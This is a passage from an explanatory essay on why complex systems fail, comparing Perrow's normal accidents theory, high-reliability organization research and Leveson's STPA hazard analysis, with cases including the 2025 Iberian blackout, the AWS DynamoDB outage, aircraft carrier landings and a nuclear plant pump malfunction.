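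The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Portugal also had a large share of wind and solar power, but it required those plants to help control voltage, and none of its plants disconnected until the Spanish collapse brought down its grid. Portugal also had a lower voltage limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voltage-control rule. Still, it suggests that a grid with so much wind and solar power wasn't bound to fail in this way.

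High voltage can also occur without solar power. On May 18, 2025, three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia had a blackout at night. ENTSO-E (2026) attributed it to running the grid above its 420 kV limit, which disconnected all the transformers between the main grid and the next voltage level down.

### An empty record

The AWS outage began with a software fault in the system that told other computers how to reach DynamoDB, a database whose replication design Amazon had model-checked years earlier. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the fault emptied DynamoDB's directory entry.

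A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan for which addresses each entry should contain. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran in separate groups of data centers and applied the plans independently, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays.
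2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The faster Enactor deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just applied.

This removed every address from the entry and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Programs could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB through its usual address in that region. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 a.m.

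Amazon calls this an "unlikely interaction", and it comes close to what Perrow described. No component had broken, and the redundancy meant to keep the service available also supplied the two Enactors that interfered with each other. However, the sequence was foreseeable in principle, although there is no sign that anyone foresaw it. Programmers have long known that a check can go out of date before a program acts on it, and one of the xv6 kernel's bugs had the same form. A model checker could have tried this ordering if someone had modeled the Planner and the Enactors, but Amazon doesn't say in its account whether anyone had.

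Restoring the entry did not end the outage. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, keeps a temporary lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases had been expiring since midnight. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, which added more attempts to the queue.

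The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other steps, they limited incoming work and began restarting the management computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

The new servers then received their network settings late, because the system that distributes those settings also had a backlog. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, run health checks and stop using any machine that fails. Some machines that were working properly now alternated between failing and passing these checks. The load balancers repeatedly removed them, and the extra checking overloaded the health-check system. This triggered an automatic safeguard that took even more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the safeguard at 9:36.

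### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The stalled lease renewals are an example of metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) illustrates this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700.

Suppose a background task cuts the server's capacity to 600 requests a second. Unanswered requests now pile up at 100 a second, so after six seconds a new request has 600 ahead of it and has to wait a full second. Suppose also that customers' computers give up after one second and send the request once more. Soon nearly every request arrives twice, and the load doubles from 700 to 1,400 requests a second. When the background task ends, the server can again handle 1,000 a second, but the queue keeps growing because 1,400 are arriving. Requests keep timing out, and the server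 wastes capacity on requests that customers' computers have already abandoned.

To end the overload, engineers have to stop the retries or turn customers away. If fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second, the server can handle them even if each one arrives twice, and the queue shrinks. Engineers can use the same arithmetic to work out when the server is vulnerable, without knowing what will cause a slowdown. The server looks equally healthy at 400 and 700 new requests a second, but at 400 it would recover from a slowdown by itself, while at 700 a slowdown lasting about ten seconds could disable it indefinitely.

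Bronson, Charapko and colleagues introduced the framework in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems. They found that metastable failures can happen without a bug, a hardware fault or a configuration error, and wrote that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable. They considered such failures much easier to explain than to predict, and left open the problem of protecting systems against unknown ones.

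Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated the problem's novelty, because the problem was already well known in control systems, operations research and health care. If he is right, some of these failures surprised programmers because they hadn't learned from other fields. That is a much weaker limit on foresight than if the failures had been impossible to foresee.

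Huang and colleagues then searched public incident reports to see how common metastable failures were. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* describes 22 of them at 11 organizations and classifies 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade as metastable. Companies mostly publish reports on their worst outages, so these numbers are weak evidence of how common metastable failures are among all failures, but they suggest that a substantial share of serious failures are metastable.

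AWS had a similar overload in 2015. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015), a brief network disruption caused the service that told DynamoDB's storage servers which data they were responsible for to become overloaded. Customers had problems for six to eight hours. The 2025 overload affected a different system, but engineers had known for ten years that a short interruption could overload one of AWS's internal services.

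Researchers have made some progress on prediction. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, presented in May 2025, five months before the AWS outage, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combined queueing theory, simulation and small-scale imitations of a service to predict the conditions under which it would be vulnerable. In *Modeling Metastability*, Haeberlen (2025) proposed a simpler model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Such methods can help engineers find vulnerable services before a trigger occurs, but only if their model includes the feedback that would sustain the overload.

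### How well the theory fits

| Failure | Hazard known? | Scenario known? | Safety device involved? | Time to intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout | Yes | Partly | Overvoltage relays, load shedding | Half an hour after the oscillations began, but only seconds once plants disconnected |
| DynamoDB unreachable | Yes, in general terms | No sign of it | Redundant Enactors | Not before the failure |
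| EC2 unable to start servers | Yes, from similar overloads | No sign of it | Automatic retries | Hours |
| Load balancers short of capacity | Yes, in general terms | No sign of it | Health checks, automatic safeguard | Hours |

The failures support Perrow's claim that safety devices create new interactions, since at least one such device was involved in each. But overvoltage relays, retries and health checks also prevent problems on ordinary days, which incident reports rarely mention.

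Tight coupling describes the last half minute before the blackout in Spain much better than the AWS outage. Amazon's engineers had hours to deal with the stalled leases, and a tested recovery procedure would probably have saved much of that time. Looser coupling also limited the damage. Some virtual servers kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

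The collision between the two Enactors is the best example of a system accident in the two events. The blackout probably doesn't qualify by the standard that led Perrow to exclude Challenger and Chernobyl. The operators' measures to damp oscillations did affect voltage through the kind of interaction he described, but weak rules, poor compliance and an unavailable power plant explain more of why the grid failed.

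Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to test EC2's recovery process regularly, a step toward the deliberate fault experiments that some companies run on live systems. Finally, it planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. That limit should help regardless of why the checks fail, even if nobody at Amazon has thought of the cause.

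## How do high-reliability organizations cope with failures nobody foresaw?

Some organizations rely more on people than on automatic limits like Amazon's to contain failures nobody foresaw. Their staff assume something unexpected will go wrong, watch for it constantly, and try to stop it while it is still small.

In the mid-1980s, soon after Perrow's book came out, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project had several names before the group settled on "high reliability". They wanted to know why organizations "with a disposition to fail had not".

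### The Berkeley studies

The researchers chose the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility whose Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was one of their sites. According to their best-known figures, air traffic controllers handled aircraft more than 75 million times in five years without a midair collision under positive radar control, and planes made more than 16,000 arrested landings on the carriers in a deployment without a deck accident. (In an arrested landing, a hook on the plane's tail catches a cable stretched across the deck.) The carrier figure must come from an unusually busy deployment or a broader count, because *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) gives 8,000 to 10,000 landings as typical.

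One officer compared working on an aircraft carrier to running San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, live bombs lying around, and a crew of 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen a plane up close. The Navy also replaces nearly the whole crew about every 40 months.

Landings on an aircraft carrier show how a crew copes. Before each one, sailors set four machines that brake the cables that stop the plane, according to its weight and speed. A setting for too heavy a plane can pull out the tail hook, and one for too light a plane can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in separate compartments set the machines by hand, so only a mistake in the tower could make all four wrong at once. People in two other places repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen may be listening. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made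 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated from this that about one setting in a million goes seriously wrong. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37% chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the record of the *Enterprise* was good but not exceptional for the fleet.

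The Navy kept no record of setting errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody can say how many the listeners caught. That number would be the best evidence of how much the listening helps.

### Catching failures early

Hazard analysis requires someone to describe a failure before it happens, but a sailor following a landing on an aircraft carrier only has to know what a normal landing sounds like to notice that something is wrong. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced crew members "monitor for deviations" in the constant radio talk more than they listen to it, and that they react almost instantly to anything that doesn't fit.

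Early detection can also make dangerous combinations of faults rarer without anyone having to identify them first. Take the earlier example of 100 independent components, each out of action one-thousandth of the time. On average, about 0.005 pairs are out of action at any moment. If the crew found and repaired every fault ten times as fast, that figure would fall by a factor of 100, and the figure for sets of four by a factor of 10,000.

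This calculation applies to visible faults that do harm only in combination with others. Quick repairs help much less against a flood that disables everything at once, or against a fault that another fault hides, as happened with the open relief valve at Three Mile Island.

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) point out that a problem is easy to deal with early on, when it is hard to spot, and much harder to deal with once it is obvious. They conclude that people often have to respond strongly to weak signals. Most weak signals come to nothing, so an organization that follows this advice will spend a good deal of time and money on false alarms.

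### Five processes

The psychologist Karl Weick joined the Berkeley researchers soon after they started. In 1999, Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five processes that they believed stopped small errors from growing into disasters. They called the result collective mindfulness.

The first process is a preoccupation with failure, which means treating any lapse as a possible sign of trouble elsewhere in the system. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool. All the aircraft were grounded because of the report, and the sailor received a commendation. A sailor who expected punishment might have kept quiet, even though a jet engine might have sucked in the tool.

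High-reliability organizations are also reluctant to simplify. Every organization has to ignore most of what it could notice, but these try not to decide too quickly that an event is familiar. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have not yet experienced every way their plant could fail, or deduced every way it could. By contrast, when insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch in 2003 and hit the left wing, NASA's managers classed the event as "almost in-family", meaning that they more or less understood it. They were wrong, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

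Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of what is happening now, as a crew does during a landing. It depends on people knowing enough about one another's jobs to recognize mistakes.

In high-reliability organizations, a commitment to resilience means being able to cope with whatever the other precautions missed. Aircraft carriers have little room for spare staff, so the Navy creates backups mostly by training people to do more than one job. Most officers could take over several tasks besides their own. The ship has no second Combat Direction Center, the room from which officers direct the fighting, but someone elsewhere on the carrier or its escort ships can do each of the center's tasks.

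The last process is deference to expertise. During flight operations, a carrier's crew behaves as though rank hardly mattered, although the ship has a steep formal hierarchy and Rochlin and colleagues expected constant formal orders and salutes. Events on deck happen too fast for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the duty to halt flying if they see something dangerous. Officers may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish sailors for a mistaken halt and often publicly praise a correct one. Roberts describes the same pattern more generally. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work, but when the tempo rises they move to whoever knows most about the problem, and managers step in only if they see something about to go wrong.

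This arrangement partly answers Perrow, who saw no clear way to combine the central control that tight coupling requires with the local freedom that complexity requires. The carrier crews had both, at different times. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that junior sailors can stop a landing but not order one. A pilot who cannot land can usually go around and try again, so a mistaken halt does little harm. The operators at Three Mile Island had no choice so obviously safe, because they had learned to fear too much water in the reactor as well as too little.

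### Wildavsky's case for error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already argued that people rely too much on foresight. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the Three Mile Island accident, he contrasted anticipation, which prevents harm, with resilience, which overcomes difficulties after they occur.

He gave two reasons for not relying too much on anticipation. First, endless things might go wrong but few actually have, so ruling them out one by one is extremely expensive. Second, a society can spend so much on prevention that it has too little left to cope with whatever it missed, and it may then have fewer but worse accidents. He suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous possibilities and keeping a variety of options, such as several sources of energy, so that no single surprise could be crippling.

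Wildavsky also thought that people learn to make things safe mainly by making mistakes. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because somebody found the faults in the earlier ones. He therefore objected to any rule that forbade a trial unless its proponents could guarantee it would not go wrong.

The Berkeley researchers could accept much of this, and resilience became one of the five processes. But they did not think trial and error suited the organizations they studied. Rochlin later listed the defining features of a high-reliability organization, and Roberts reproduces the list. One feature is that the organization avoids learning its main task by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". A utility can learn from a broken pump but may not get a second chance after a core melts. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agreed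 that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he still held that resilience was usually the better strategy.

The history of aircraft carriers partly supports Wildavsky. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and only seven in 2015. The comparison does not adjust for how much the Navy flew, and some of the improvement came from engineering, such as the angled flight deck and better landing lights introduced after the Second World War. But crews also had to learn how to use the new equipment, and nobody could write the instructions in advance. They learned by trial and error at sea, sometimes fatally, and modern crews can avoid doing the same largely because of what those earlier crews learned. When the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large carrier in the 1980s, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its crew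 would lose lives while learning unless they were remarkably lucky.

### How much these organizations still anticipate

The Navy's thick manuals of flight procedures record some of that experience. Rochlin and colleagues call them "the book of historical errors" because the procedures mostly forbid actions that have gone badly before. The manuals don't explain how to make the whole ship work smoothly. One senior chief said this material "rarely helps when you really need it", but that people had to know it.

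Crews also prepare by drilling. Before a deployment, a carrier's crew spends many weeks learning to handle single aircraft on deck and many more practicing with increasing numbers. On one ship the researchers followed, two weeks of this training was cut to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

Air traffic controllers anticipate trouble by keeping planes several miles apart, which leaves room for mistakes nobody has specifically predicted. Weick and Sutcliffe say that three of the five processes they describe in high-reliability organizations mainly help people anticipate problems, while only resilience and deference to expertise mainly help contain them. By "anticipate" they mostly mean noticing that events are starting to depart from the plan, rather than writing down a scenario years in advance.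 Even so, a crew would struggle to notice such a departure without a plan to compare events against.

Dulac and colleagues think that researchers who study high-reliability organizations undervalued formal analysis. Weick had written that these organizations replace trial and error with imagination, stories and simulations. Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers do the same thing more rigorously in hazard analysis, and that some serious accidents happened because people used less complete methods to save money. This is a fair warning to managers who want to replace an expensive analysis with a discussion about mindfulness. It is less persuasive as a criticism of aircraft carriers, whose crews had manuals and drills as well as stories.

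### Do the processes make organizations safer?

The field studies cannot show that the five processes cause safety, because the Berkeley group chose organizations that already seemed reliable and then looked for what they had in common. An unreliable organization might have had the same processes. Roberts accepts that most research on high reliability still has this flaw. She adds that the group studied only parts of organizations, such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations, and may have missed problems that arise between those parts and the rest.

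For *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,685 registered nurses in 125 units at 13 Catholic hospitals in the United States. The nurses rated nine statements about how people on their unit behaved, such as that they usually discuss what to look out for when they hand over to the next shift, and that they talk about mistakes and how to learn from them. Vogus and Sutcliffe averaged the answers within each unit. For the 94 units with error and fall reports, they tested whether these averages were statistically related to the number of medication errors and patient falls reported over the next six months.

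In Vogus and Sutcliffe's model, which adjusts for the number of patients per nurse, the type of unit and several other factors, a unit scoring one point higher on the nurse survey would report about 49% fewer medication errors and 47% fewer falls. A full point is a big difference between units, since the unit a nurse worked in accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in nurses' answers. A unit scoring half a point higher would report about 29% fewer medication errors and 27% fewer falls.

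These effects are large, and the survey came before the incidents, so the incidents could not have influenced how nurses rated their unit. But no one assigned units at random to behave mindfully, and other differences between well-run and badly run units may have contributed to the effects. The results also can't show which of the five processes matters. Vogus and Sutcliffe wrote statements for each, but the answers were so closely correlated that they treated all nine statements as a single measure.

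The number of reported errors is a problematic measure. The Field Guide notes that the 1999 paper drew on research by Amy Edmondson, who had found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses were more open about them. Vogus and Sutcliffe's own figures contain a hint of this. With the other factors held constant, units reported about 22% more medication errors for each additional point of nurses' trust in their manager.

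The survey understates how much safer mindful units are if those units are also more honest about errors, and overstates it if nurses on some units give the expected answers on the questionnaire but don't file incident reports. Vogus and Sutcliffe checked this by asking nurse managers about the quality of care, and found that managers gave lower ratings to units with more reported errors. This is somewhat reassuring, but the managers probably knew about the incident reports when they rated the units.

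Researchers in Switzerland who used the scale found the link for medication errors but not for falls. A link for falls but not for medication errors would have been more convincing, because a fall is harder to overlook than a late dose. However, nurses may have less control over falls than over medication.

Self-reports can show that nurses on the same unit agree about how they work together, and that this agreement goes with fewer reported incidents, but not that the nurses behave as they say. Vogus and Sutcliffe recommended direct observation as a next step. Even with observation, the incidents studied would be medication errors and falls, which are hazards every nurse already knows about. Preventing them is a different task from catching a combination of failures that nobody has imagined, and there are no comparable statistics on the latter.

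### Sagan's near misses

The most troubling evidence against high-reliability theory comes from a 1993 book by Scott Sagan, which compared it with the rival theory using the history of American nuclear forces. These forces had discipline, money and redundancy, and they had never started a war by accident. Sagan expected that record to favor high-reliability theory, but he found a long series of near misses in the archives.

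During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also sounded at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they believed a war had begun. They were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway and signaled them to stop.

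In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early warning radar at Thule, Greenland. It was circling there as a backup so that, if the radar went silent, its crew could report whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary fault. If the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, the backup itself would have produced false evidence of an attack. Sagan also found that the military often explained near misses away or kept them secret, which made them hard to learn from.

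Both incidents support Perrow's claim that safety devices create unexpected interactions. At Volk Field, however, people detected the mistake and stopped the planes with very little time to spare, as high-reliability researchers would hope. Telling good practice from luck would require a count of similar incidents, including how far each one got and what stopped it. Sagan's evidence about secrecy is more damaging to the high-reliability view. An organization that hides its near misses lacks the preoccupation with failure that the other processes depend on, and people can't detect this from its perfect record.

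Perrow welcomed Sagan's book in 1994 as support for his theory. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed that good organizations could prevent accidents forever. They said they had described how some unusually reliable organizations worked, which was compatible with Perrow's account of why such organizations were rare. Their early work supports this. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the idea of normal accidents seemed "as well grounded in experience as in theory", and presented their cases as exceptions that needed explaining.

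This reply makes high-reliability theory easier to defend but less useful. If the theory only describes what reliable organizations do, managers have no assurance that copying them will work, and an accident at one of them would not count against the theory. The dispute over whether any safety record could refute either side arises as much from this reply as from Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable.

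### Were these the right organizations to study?

Dulac and colleagues' more basic objection is that the Berkeley group studied systems to which Perrow's theory doesn't apply. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, and in peacetime a carrier's officers can delay flights or send planes elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". If so, the systems are neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex, and their safety is what Perrow would predict.

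The objection is convincing for air traffic control. Rochlin and colleagues themselves said that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" of what their system can do. It is harder to apply to aircraft carriers, where the same researchers wrote that nobody, on or off the ship, could know the content and sequence of every task needed for safe flying. One of the researchers tried to arrange aircraft on the model that crews use to plan the deck, and jammed it so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard. People can understand each machine on a carrier and still be surprised by how planes, fuel, weapons and hundreds of sailors interact.

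Dulac and colleagues also argue that a carrier can easily put safety first in peacetime because it then has no conflicting goal. The ship that lost two weeks of training is evidence against this, since its crew faced budget pressure in peacetime. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* as evidence that combat makes carriers less reliable, but the ship ran onto a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought a demanding exercise was partly responsible. This suggests that pressure can erode safety even in peacetime, which is a more serious problem for high-reliability theory than the one Dulac and colleagues raised.

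The list of systems studied includes fire crews and a power grid but leaves out the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Nuclear plants are Perrow's standard example of a complex, tightly coupled system, so Diablo Canyon is the fairest test among the Berkeley sites. It is still a weak test, because most American nuclear plants have avoided serious accidents, whatever their staff's habits. Comparing many plants would be more informative than studying a single good one.

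It is also hard to decide who is right because coupling may depend partly on how people behave. According to The Field Guide, the 1999 paper argued that mindful people make a system easier to understand and loosen its coupling. For example, a carrier deck where any sailor can stop the flying has more slack than one where only the captain can. A researcher who calls carriers loosely coupled may therefore be describing something the crew has achieved. If coupling does depend partly on behavior, Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory would both imply that operators should find ways to stop or slow the process, though the theories would still differ on systems that nobody can stop.

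Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the label "highly reliable" means much. Roberts had proposed applying it to any organization that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. They reply that almost any hazardous organization could pass this test, because one can imagine a catastrophe at every moment of the day. They would prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity, and they say that carrier landings have a higher rate than many other risky activities. That is a good argument against ranking organizations by Roberts's test, but it doesn't make the crews' methods less useful. Landing on a ship may be so difficult that even an excellent crew has more accidents than an average airport.

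### When detection comes too late

Catching a failure early works only if somebody can see it and has the time and means to act. The Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico in May 2000 shows that having time is not enough. In Weick and Sutcliffe's account, a crew lit a controlled fire at 8 p.m. on a Thursday to clear dry grass and brush. One edge was hard to put out. Around midnight Mike Powell, who was in charge, sent exhausted firefighters home, which left only six people on the fire. At 3 a.m. he asked for 20 fresh firefighters, but the dispatcher told him that a supervisor would have to decide at 7 a.m. A helicopter arrived at 10:30 a.m. without a water bucket, and the new crew arrived at 11 a.m. The fire escaped at 1 p.m. Two days later, unexpected winds drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes and did much of its billion dollars' worth of damage.

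Powell had recognized the problem ten hours before the fire escaped, so early detection worked. Deference to expertise failed, because Powell understood the fire but could not get help from the person who controlled the crews.

Another fault was almost impossible to detect on the mountain. Powell had rated the burn's difficulty on several factors using a form he found online, which had a scale of 1 to 3 instead of the correct 1 to 5. Nobody at the five federal agencies that managed such fires had noticed that the wrong form was online. On the correct scale, the same judgments would have classed the burn as moderately to highly complex. A highly complex burn would have required more firefighters and a leader with qualifications Powell didn't have. However alert the crew was, the incorrect rating had led them to expect a manageable fire.

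Weick and Sutcliffe knew the outcome when they picked out the warnings, and Perrow would ask how many other burns had tired crews and slow dispatchers but caused no damage. But four other controlled fires had escaped nearby in the previous two weeks, and at least that warning was hard to dismiss even beforehand.

A strong response to a weak signal can also make matters worse. Before the Iberian blackout, the operators at Red Eléctrica responded promptly to the oscillations, but their measures raised the voltage. Deference to expertise would hardly have helped them in the last seconds, once power plants had begun to disconnect. Amazon's engineers had hours to deal with the stalled leases, so practice in recovering from surprises could have helped them.

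Sometimes nobody can see the whole problem. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it, but none of them knew how it would affect the others. In such a case, even a watchful sailor may see nothing wrong to report, because each part may look normal to the people responsible for it.

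Watching for deviations also requires a fairly stable idea of what is normal. Schulman (2021) offers the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of uncertainty so great that reliability may not be the right standard for judging performance. Unlike an aircraft carrier's crew, officials facing a new virus had no well-rehearsed routine to compare events with.

Some systems have no crew. As the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The programmers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software had both worked as designed. Radio signals take minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so the lander would have crashed before anyone could notice the mistake. Engineers could have prevented the loss only before the descent, by working out what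 the software would do if the legs gave a false signal.

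## Can hazards be controlled without listing every way they could arise?

The engineers of the Mars Polar Lander could have saved it without predicting the false signal from its legs. If the software had discarded every landing signal that arrived high above the ground, the engines would have kept running, whatever caused the signal. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll propose precautions of this kind in response to Perrow. They agree with him that people usually can't predict every scenario in a complex system, but they think engineers who know the hazards can often design a system to avoid them, or at least limit the harm.

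### Remedies other than redundancy

Perrow argues that safety devices add complexity. His argument is strongest for redundancy and added protective equipment, and Dulac and colleagues accept it in those cases. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant to the core, and part of the core melted.

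Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or separate parts so that trouble can't spread. They can give plugs different shapes so that nobody connects the wrong wires. Several of these remedies reduce the number of interactions, so Perrow's argument doesn't apply to them.

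The objection is a little unfair, because Perrow did praise some redesigns, such as the one of air traffic control. He doubted that redesign could go far enough in a nuclear plant. A list of general remedies doesn't show that it can, because engineers have to show that for each system.

Other precautions limit the harm once a hazard has arisen. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. A gauge for the water level in the core would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island whichever valve or pipe had leaked. But whether lifeboats help still depends on how the accident unfolds, because the crew needs time to launch them. The ferry off Zeebrugge capsized within minutes.

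### Accidents in which nothing fails

A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause a loss. Leveson separates the two because either can exist without the other. The Mars lander's software, for example, was reliable but not safe. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) attributes most software-related losses to mistaken requirements. Either the engineers misunderstood how the rest of the system would behave, or they left out some of the conditions the software would meet. Making such software more reliable wouldn't prevent these losses, because it would only follow the mistaken requirements more consistently.

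Ray Torok of the Electric Power Research Institute said that faulty software can still be perfectly safe if the surrounding design handles its faults. He was speaking at a hearing recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, replied that he had never seen anyone deliver code without errors, however long they had tested it, and yet the systems worked.

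Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state the limits a system must stay within, such as a maximum reactor pressure, and then work out which people, software and equipment will keep it within them. Component failures still matter, but only as one of the ways that control can fail.

### STPA on a train door

Leveson built a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this idea. Her MIT colleague John Thomas gives a small example in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, where he applies STPA to a train's automatic doors.

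The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, in this case passenger injuries and deaths. Then they list the hazards that could lead to those losses. Thomas gives three: the doors close on somebody, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and people can't get out in an emergency.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The door controller can send the doors commands to open, stop opening, close or stop closing. Sensors report the doors' position and whether anyone is in the way. Other equipment reports whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The controller's current record of these conditions is called its process model, and it may be wrong.

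The analysts then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, doesn't give it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. In Thomas's example, the process model has four variables with three possible values each and one with four. That makes 324 combinations (3⁴ × 4) to consider for each command, but most of the differences between them don't matter. If nobody is in the doorway, the command to open reduces to five cases:

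| Circumstances | Controller opens the doors | Controller doesn't open them |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, no emergency | Hazardous | Safe |
| Moving, emergency | Hazardous | Hazardous |
| Stopped, emergency | Safe | Hazardous |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped at a platform, no emergency | Safe | Safe |

In an emergency on a moving train, opening the doors and keeping them closed are both hazardous. Thomas resolves this conflict with a design in which passengers move to other cars while the train stops, and the doors open only after it has stopped. In his analysis of a nuclear plant, he finds a harder conflict over a valve that isolates a steam generator. In seven of the 16 combinations of conditions he lists, a pipe or tube has burst and the other cooling systems are inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. Thomas suggests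 that it may be best to leave the valve open for limited cooling until the operators find a solution.

Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which are reasons a controller might give an unsafe command or a safe command might have no effect. They work from a standard list of possible causes, including late or missing feedback, flawed software, conflicting commands from another controller, and motors that don't respond. Suppose the door controller calculates the train's speed from how fast the wheels turn. If the brakes lock the wheels on icy rails, the train slides while the sensor correctly reports that the wheels have stopped. The doors could then open on a moving train even though no part had broken.

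The engineers must now enforce the limit that the doors do not open while the train is moving. They could add an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds, to cut power to the door motors when the train is moving faster than walking pace. It would work against a careless driver, a conflicting command or a software bug, even one that nobody had found. But if it used the same wheel sensor as the controller, it would fail on icy rails. The engineers can therefore ignore most of the scenarios, but they still have to find the few that would defeat the interlock.

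Even this small analysis has a gap. Thomas lists "unknown" as a possible value for the train's motion, but his table covers only trains that are moving or stopped. His final rule opens the doors only if the process model shows the train as stopped. If the motion sensor failed during a fire, the rule would keep the doors shut even on a stationary train. Unless the designers had provided another way out, passengers could not get out, which is the third hazard on his list.

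### A blind trial

EPRI tested STPA on a real malfunction at a nuclear plant, involving a steam-driven pump that supplies high-pressure water to the reactor. During a routine test, the operators pressed the start button two or three times, and each time the system shut itself off.

Bruce Geddes, who presented the trial to the committee with Torok and Thomas, explained what had happened:

1. The valve that admits steam to the turbine was closed but leaking, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The control room displayed the flow of water, not the turbine's speed, and nobody knew.
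2. A second valve, the governor valve, should have closed and reset after the previous run. It does so only if the turbine slows down enough, so it was still wide open.
3. When the operators pressed the button, the first valve began to open. The software would accept this as a genuine demand for water only once the valve was 17 percent open.
4. Until then, the software would close the governor valve if the turbine passed 1,000 revolutions per minute, to protect the turbine from leaking steam.
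5. A turbine starting from rest could not have reached that speed in time. This one had a head start, so the software shut it down.

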